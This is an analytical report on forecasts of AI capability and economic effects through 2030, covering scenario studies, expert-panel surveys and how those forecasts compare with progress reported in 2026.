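Models probably already have the abilities that both software benchmarks test. Most SWE-bench tasks are small repairs to one or two files, and the best models scored about 70% on the benchmark in 2025. RE-Bench tasks are about a working day long, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that properly covered large, open-ended projects, such as building a new database from a general description, so it made no dated forecast for them. OpenAI's figures for its own staff's research tasks suggest that AI is still weaker on such projects.

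In mathematics, Epoch AI expected an assistant that could fill in the details of a proof sketch, find relevant results and translate proofs into a form a computer can check. It thought AI could plausibly prove substantial results on its own before 2030. AI did so in 2026 with the Navier–Stokes problem.

The biology forecasts are not yet due, and Epoch AI expected the advances they predict to reach patients slowly. A new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval, so nearly all the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 were already in trials in 2025. AI can shorten the search for promising molecules, but laboratories still have to test them. Predictions of how any two proteins will interact were also much less reliable than predictions of a single protein's shape.

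In weather forecasting, AI was already matching or beating conventional methods in 2025. AI models could be 10 to 30% more accurate than conventional methods for temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall. One model, GenCast, produced a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while the leading conventional methods needed hours on a supercomputer. Epoch AI expected the next gains to come from better probability estimates for rare events such as hurricanes, and from new sources of measurements. AI still depended on conventional methods, because researchers trained it on weather records that those methods helped reconstruct.

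Across all these fields, Epoch AI expected AI assistants to raise researchers' productivity at desk work by at least 10 to 20%. It based this on studies of programmers. Six found gains of 20 to 70%, but a seventh, with perhaps the most careful method, found that AI slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. All these studies used models that are now old.

### The four scenarios

Epoch AI treats continued growth as the default, but the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that progress by 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. The report, from February 2026, draws on OECD research to make these possibilities more specific. That research, by Hobbs and colleagues, used evidence available up to October 2025 and describes four scenarios because it separates stopping from slowing.

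If progress stalls, the AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. It answers questions well and does short tasks, but people have to write detailed instructions and check the results. Companies keep finding new uses for it. Progress could stall if larger models stop improving, or if training in mathematics and programming fails to help with other kinds of reasoning. The main argument against this scenario is that some new methods will almost certainly appear within five years.

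If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days. It still learns little from experience, and robots work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses. In this scenario, researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, as they had with antibiotics after the 1960s.

If progress continues, AI will be able to do many month-long professional projects on a computer while people set the general direction. It will still be weaker at learning on the job and handling complicated physical or social situations. Hobbs and colleagues compare this progress to the steady doubling of computer chips' power over five decades.

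If progress accelerates, by 2030 AI would match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work, pursue broad goals without supervision and keep learning. Robots would still do worse than people at most jobs they weren't designed for. The acceleration would probably come from a combination of larger models, new methods and AI's contribution to AI research. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent it, even if AI became an excellent programmer.

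Hobbs and colleagues also estimated the length of software task that AI would complete half the time in each scenario by mid-2030:

| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | doublings keep their current pace | 24 days |
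| Progress accelerates | each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | more than a month |

They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The experts they consulted expected something like the two middle scenarios but thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI might far surpass people by 2030, while others doubted that it would match them even in the following decades. Bengio and colleagues also report that experts disagree on the most likely path. If current trends continue, they expect AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. They also cite a possible 125-fold increase in training compute. At Epoch AI's lower growth rate, that increase would take about three and a half years.

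The British Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* similarly describes five futures, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". They differ in the speed of technical progress and in other factors, such as how widely people adopt AI and whether countries cooperate.

### How the scenarios compare with 2026

The OECD seems to count a day as 24 hours of work in its estimates. A two-hour horizon that doubles every seven months from October 2025 reaches about 560 hours by mid-2030, which is 24 such days, or 14 ordinary working weeks. The two days in the slower scenario would therefore be about 48 hours of work, a little more than one working week.

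On this measure, AI has already progressed faster than in any of the four scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, passed the limit of the stalled scenario the month the OECD paper came out. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon, which METR reported in November 2026, is close to what the slower scenario reaches only in mid-2030. By the same arithmetic, AI would have reached 40 hours in spring 2028 at the old pace of progress, and around the end of 2027 with the assumed acceleration.

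METR's recent estimates are rough, and it changed its set of tasks in November, so the exact lead is uncertain. Software is also the area where AI has improved most. Robots, which still work more reliably in factories than in homes, fit the slower scenario much better. But the experts consulted by Hobbs and colleagues seem to have underestimated AI's near-term progress in software, contrary to Amara's law.

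The accelerating scenario also shows why a curve can't be extended indefinitely. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings would take only 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The time horizon would be about 65 working years in mid-2030 and infinite in August 2031. Growth would have to slow before then, but the formula can't be used to predict when or why.

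### What can break a trend

Progress could also be faster than Epoch AI projects, and it names automated AI research as an important way this could happen. Its projections assume that new ideas and more compute depend on each other, so automated researchers would soon stop making progress without extra chips to run experiments on. If ideas matter more than Epoch AI assumes, better AI could speed up the development of its successor before new data centres are built.

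Forecasts based on benchmark scores may be too optimistic, because the scores can overstate ability. But the method can also miss progress, because there is no trend to extrapolate when models score close to zero. Epoch AI gave the example of a model that could "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem". Larger models had not yet shown much improvement on this task, but AI managed it about a year later. For the same reason, Epoch AI says its method can't predict when AGI will arrive. Some of the abilities AGI needs may not be measured by any benchmark, and others may suddenly improve after years of no progress.

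The strongest recent evidence of a break from earlier trends comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. It contains the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first and largest stage of training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

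Progress should have slowed according to standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute. In the simplest version, loss falls by the same percentage every time compute grows fourfold. If that percentage is 5%, a loss of 1.00 falls to 0.95 after one year of fourfold growth, then to about 0.90 and 0.86, so each year's improvement is slightly smaller than the last. To make loss fall seven times as fast with unchanged methods, OpenAI would have had to multiply its training compute by about 4^7, or 16,000, in a year. No company could have done that, so most of the acceleration must have come from better methods or data.

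The record covers one company and one kind of text, and the fast period is less than a year long. A few large improvements could have caused it and might not be repeated. A lower loss also doesn't translate into new abilities at a fixed rate. But OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In that case, Epoch AI could be right about the compute, chips and electricity of 2030 and still have greatly underestimated the models' abilities.

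## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same large group of experts about AI roughly once a month. The experts expected AI to improve and spread a great deal by 2030, and AI has already passed their 2030 forecasts for difficult mathematics and programming tests. But in spring 2026, when asked to assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts gave a median arrival year of 2050.

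### Who answers, and how

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 experts and is due to run for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they chose people policymakers would be likely to consult. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, a group that the AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The institute weights the public's answers to match the population, although most of these people had been unusually keen participants in earlier studies.

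According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in August and September 2025. About 82% of the panel's experts replied, compared with 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the panel's members had already agreed to take part.

For most quantities, each person gives a low, middle and high number. The result should have a one-in-four chance of falling below the low number, an even chance of falling below the middle one, and a one-in-four chance of exceeding the high one. The institute reports the median of the middle numbers. Members also explain their answers in writing. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

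This design comes close to a fair test of Amara's law, which older forecasts could not provide. The same people often forecast the same quantity for the next year or two, for 2030 and for 2040, and say how sure they are. So far, the institute can check only the forecasts for the earliest dates.

### The first forecasts for 2030

The first three waves of questions, in the second half of 2025, produced these median forecasts from the experts:

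| Quantity | Forecast for 2030 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 7% | about 1% (2025) |
| Share of US work hours in which generative AI helps | 18% | 5.7% (end of 2025) |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 15% | 6% (2025) |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 20% | 0.27% (late 2024) |
| Private investment in AI worldwide | $260 billion a year | $130 billion (2024) |
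| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% | 94% (September 2026) |
| Chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd, a panel member, gives the latest figures for FrontierMath and AI at work. The values for electricity, companionship, driverless cars and investment are the ones the forecasters started from. The investment series covers only some private deals and omits much of what large companies spend on their own data centres, so it is far smaller than total AI spending.

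The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions. Its median forecasts for 2030 were 50% on FrontierMath, 10% of work hours and 12% of ride-hailing trips. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and expected slightly less progress where they differed.

### How the forecasts have fared

The panel badly underestimated progress in mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025. By September 2026, AI had passed the experts' forecast for the end of 2030. About 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by then, compared with 6% of the public. Todd was more optimistic than most and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but AI beat that score a year earlier.

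The programming forecast proved wrong even sooner. In Wave 4, in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

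The jump to 33% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, three different ones in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those four had solved.

Wave 4 also covered the AI industry. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's projected 10-gigawatt training run would use about a ninth of that. The experts expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies, a share that was 15% in 2023. They also expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee in 2030, up from $14.2 million.

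Wave 5, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's short summary had lost the nuance of the full report. By July, the institute's own analysis suggested that AI had matched superforecasters. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

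Forecasters also appear to have underestimated the use of AI at work, but they may have overestimated how fast it would grow. Most expected AI to be used for 4% of work hours at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a starting value of 2%, from an early version of another study, so they were predicting that use would double. The newer version of that study gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, use grew by only about 40%. To reach 18% at the end of 2030, it now has to grow by about 26% a year.

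The electricity forecast may be somewhat high. The United States uses a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so an increase from 1% to 7% would add about 250. The International Energy Agency's projection implies that AI facilities worldwide will use roughly 385 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025. Both forecasts can be right only if nearly two thirds of that growth happens in the United States.

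The driverless share of ride-hailing trips would have to slightly more than double every year from late 2024 to reach 20% by the end of 2030. Waymo's paid rides grew faster than that up to early 2026, but their growth may have slowed since.

### How much the experts disagree

Some of the experts' widest disagreement is about medicine. The most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

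Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in all the forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to differences between experts. The panel members' uncertainty about their own answers is therefore about as large as their disagreement with one another. The split would be exactly even if, for example, one expert predicted that AI will help with 10% of work hours, another predicted 30%, and each expected a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. Each expert's own variance, the square of that error, would be 10² = 100. The two predictions are also each 10 points from their average of 20%, so disagreement would add another 10² = 100.

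Profession explains very little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between the four professional groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20. Economists were not generally more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in industry were not generally more optimistic. The panel as a whole expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

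### The three scenarios and the 23% figure

Wave 1 also described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It writes respectable short stories and resolves most customer complaints. Household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional human guidance, and nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between these two. All three describe what AI can do as reliably and cheaply as a professional, whether or not anyone uses it.

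The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario, 49% to the moderate one and 28% to the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances experts saw of the world being closest to each scenario, rather than as predictions of how the panel would vote.

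In November 2025, critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. One panel member might be certain that 23% of the others would choose the rapid scenario and the rest the moderate one. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone would choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody would. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of getting the most votes.

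The figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. With three options, a scenario needs more than a third of the votes to come first, so an expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of coming first from zero to about 69% (69% × 1/3 = 23%).

One of the institute's researchers defended the question, arguing that there is no objective test of which scenario came closest. The panel's later vote can serve as the result, which lets the institute reward accurate answers. The institute had nevertheless corrected its wording by early December. The paper now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that progress was closest to the rapid scenario.

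The critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that respondents had no slower option. The same researcher replied that people who expected less progress could still pick it as the closest match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. As of December 2026, the slow scenario describes household robots fairly well, but it is already out of date for mathematics and, given GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, for software.

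### What the panel expects of AGI

Wave 8, in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for AGI. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

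The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it doesn't. With that included, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians being multiplied may come from different people. If the chance grew steadily from the time of the survey to 2039, it would be very roughly 7% by the end of 2030.

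These answers are another reason not to read the earlier 23% as a probability. The rapid scenario seems at least as demanding as this definition of AGI, so experts who thought it had a 23% chance of happening by 2030 would be unlikely to give AGI only a 20% chance by 2039. The two questions are not exactly comparable, because the rapid scenario only has to be the closest of the three to what happens.

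The panel expected much quicker progress on METR's time horizon. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

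AI will probably reach the eight-hour mark earlier than either group expected. In spring 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours, an eighth of Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon at 50% success. If the same ratio applies to GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about five hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models would pass eight hours by early 2027. This estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks in November.

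Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts now gave a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10.

Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. While 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', whereas most of the tournament participants the institute contacted after GPT-4's release had stood by their forecasts.

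Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But about two thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships.

### If progress is slow, and if it is rapid

The two latest waves covered the dangers and benefits of AI. For many questions, the institute told forecasters to assume slow or rapid progress by 2030. Forecasters did not have to say how likely each scenario was, which avoids the earlier confusion between votes and probabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios in a similar way to study the economy.

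The table gives the median expert's answers. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers Wave 9. The rest come from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers Wave 10.

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
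| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. In the experts' forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe about twelve times as likely by 2030, with a chance of 1%, and five times as likely by 2050, with a chance of 5%. Without assuming a scenario, experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

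The experts thought smaller disasters much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by that year roughly 15%.

Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after Wave 9 closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not settle the forecasting question, because Anthropic had already released both models.

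In Wave 10, in June and July 2026, experts estimated how much people would want to be paid to give up AI. The median expert thought the average American chatbot user would ask for about $450 a month in 2026, and $1,500 a month in 2030 if progress was rapid. But the experts expected average life satisfaction to stay almost the same in either scenario.

Even with rapid progress, the experts expected many effects to take decades. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, yet the experts still expected half a million people to die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would reduce deaths much in the near term while poverty and inadequate health systems remained.

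### Why the experts still expect AGI so late

The panel's AGI question is much harder for AI to satisfy than any benchmark. Under the panel's definition, AGI would not have arrived if AI met the standard in 199 of 200 occupations and failed in the last one. Mathematics and programming also suit reinforcement learning unusually well. The definition excludes physical work, so slow progress in household robots can't explain the late date.

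The wording may explain some of it. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, asking about all occupations instead of all tasks made the forecast date 56 years later. The panel's definition also refers to every occupation, which may have made people think of jobs that seem hard to automate.

The experts must also expect AI's progress on software tasks either to slow sharply or to help little with other work. Their median forecasts put AGI twenty years after AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would double 34 times in those twenty years, and AI could then complete software tasks that would take a person about 70 million working years.

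The experts may instead still be underestimating progress. They expected AI to take more than five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took little more than one. That error is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because the panel's largest errors are on tests chosen for their difficulty, and its forecasts of adoption have been much closer. If AGI also came in a fifth of the expected time, the wait from 2026 would be about five years instead of 24, and AGI would arrive in 2031 instead of 2050.

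Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the benchmark scores. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and so forecast something between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. On these tests, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score may be much closer to a high one than it looks. The first error could also make a forecast of AGI too late, but the second mainly affects forecasts of test scores.

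The AGI forecasts also predate some of the strongest evidence. Wave 8 closed four months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution and six months before METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week.

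## What economists and others expect AI to do to the economy by 2030

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 without changing American economic growth much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues report that the median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. Growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. So far, AI's clearest boost to growth has come from building data centres rather than from the work AI does.

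### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only two of the economists came from the study's list of famous names, such as Nobel laureates, though Karger and colleagues call the group "leading" in their summary. The other economists study AI, growth or technological change, and 37% of all 69 had published in a top-five economics journal.

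The organisers invited 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121, or about 2.5%. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those who did not, so the organisers weighted their answers by experience and continent. The weighting made little difference to most results.

### Conditional forecasts

Someone who predicts ordinary growth may think that AI will stall, or that even very capable AI will have little effect on the economy. To tell these views apart, Karger and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Participants estimated the chances that experts would judge AI progress by 2030 to have been slow, moderate or rapid, in scenarios much like those used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They then forecast the economy under each scenario and gave an overall forecast that didn't assume any of them.

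On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median growth forecasts for the three were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting each growth rate by its scenario's chance gives

(0.386 × 2.0%) + (0.474 × 2.6%) + (0.140 × 3.3%) ≈ 2.5%,

which matches the overall forecast that economists gave directly. The match is only approximate, because the sum combines average probabilities with median growth rates.

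| Median economist's forecast for 2030 | Starting value | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in total factor productivity per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |

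Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and equipment can't explain. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

Five years of growth at 3.3% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 4% larger. AI specialists and superforecasters expected rapid progress to bring slightly faster growth, at 3.7% a year. The combined forecast of economists and AI specialists was 3.5% for 2030. The figure of around 4% in the paper's abstract is their combined forecast for 2050.

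Economists' forecasts of labor force participation differed by 2.2 percentage points between slow and rapid AI progress, or about six million of America's 270 million adults. They expected unemployment to reach only 6% even with rapid progress, partly because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. They also expected typical households to gain, but the richest to gain more. Their forecast for median household income in 2030 was about $83,000 with slow progress and $87,000 with rapid progress.

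The economists' forecast of 2.5% is close to recent growth but higher than most official and commercial forecasts. Of nine other forecasts for the same period, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They combined the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, including the range each economist thought plausible, and traced the variation to four sources:

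| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about how a given level of AI would affect growth. But the economists' uncertainty about their own answers is about five times as large as their disagreement with one another.

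The same method can produce the opposite result. Karger and colleagues show this with two invented forecasters. If AI progress is rapid, the first expects growth of 8% and the second 6%. If it is slower, both expect about 2%. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the second 10%, so their overall forecasts are 4.4% and about 2.8%. In this example, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the variation and disagreement about its effects only 3%.

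The economists expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so the chance they gave it had little effect on their overall growth forecasts. A quarter of them put that chance at 6.7% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. If they kept the chance at 14% but expected rapid progress to bring 10% growth, their overall forecast would rise by about 0.9 points.

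The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers to a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 support this. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study, but still forecast overall growth of 2.5%.

Some of the disagreement may still be about AI. "Rapid progress" has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI that barely met the description while another imagined AI far beyond it. Others assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics than the scenario described. The calculation counts all these differences as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the distortion is small, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way.

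### Why they expect so little growth

The economists' most common reason was slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration.

Tasks that people still have to do limit the gains too. If AI cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up a tenth of the economy, total costs fall by 3%, or about 0.6% a year over five years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this kind of calculation in 2024 and put the gain at only about 0.07 percentage points a year, because most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value or hard to automate reliably. Aghion and Bunel got 0.5 to 1.3 points with different assumptions about tasks and adoption. They started from an estimate of what GPT-4 could do, and today's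 models can do much more.

The timing of the question also keeps the 2030 figure low. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast is an average for 2025 to 2029. Even AI that transformed the economy immediately would have little time to affect that average.

But that can't explain the long-run forecast. Even if AI progress is rapid by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, when companies will have had about fifteen years to adopt the technology. The economists have allowed for the short-run disappointment described by Amara's law, but they may be underestimating AI's long-run effect. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the forecasts may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

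### The case for faster growth

Economists who expect much faster growth think AI could remove the main limit on it, the number of people available to work and do research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, greater output pays for more computers, which do more work and make more discoveries. This raises output again, so growth keeps accelerating. Some economists have discussed rates of around 30% a year, at which the economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 21 years at 3.3%.

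The comparison with electricity is much weaker if AI can do nearly everything, because electrified factories still needed people to run the machines and work out how to use them. But if even a few essential tasks still require people, those tasks will limit what automating the rest can achieve. The survey's rapid scenario allows for this, since AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all. Erdil and Besiroglu, who set out the arguments for explosive growth, gave it only about even odds by 2100, even if AI can broadly replace human labour.

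Computer scientists seem more open to this argument than economists. In the panel's version of the survey, the median computer scientist expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5% a year by 2030, and a quarter expected at least 9.3%. The median economist on the panel expected 3%.

### Adoption and productivity in 2026

About a quarter of American business establishments now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Large firms use it more. In October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to the Bureau's results charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The Bureau used to ask only about using AI to produce goods or services, but in November 2025 it began asking about any business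 function, so comparing new figures with the much lower older ones is not a reliable way to measure how fast adoption has grown.

Companies that use AI may not use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

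These executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost 0.5% a year. That is about the difference between the economists' productivity forecasts for slow and moderate AI progress. The executives also expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7%, while employees expected an increase of 0.5%.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' study may have underestimated adoption. Their median forecast was that AI would assist with 10.1% of work hours in 2030, well below the panel's 18%. The share was already 5.7% at the end of 2025, so growth of only about 12% a year would bring it to 10.1% by the end of 2030.

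### The data-centre boom

Investment in data centres can raise growth before AI makes anyone more productive, but estimates of its effect have varied widely. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. Many readers concluded that AI accounted for nearly all growth.

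That conclusion does not account for imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so if a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, including $75 million on foreign equipment, only $25 million adds to American GDP. Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) reports that the consultancy Capital Economics estimates AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and expects about the same in 2026.

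Federal Reserve economists found a larger effect in the first quarter of 2026. They estimated that AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1% annualized growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, so AI investment would have added more if companies had bought more of the equipment at home.

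Furman's latest estimate of the AI boom's contribution to growth is also far lower than the 2025 calculation suggested. In November 2026 Furman put it at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. If the boom ended, most of the lost orders would be for foreign equipment. Furman therefore expected falling share prices to do the most damage to the American economy, because investors who lose money tend to spend less.

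Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is increasing. If companies spent the same amount every year, GDP would stay higher but would not keep growing as a result. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects this boost to growth to peak by early 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). After that, any lasting increase in growth would have to come from people using AI productively.

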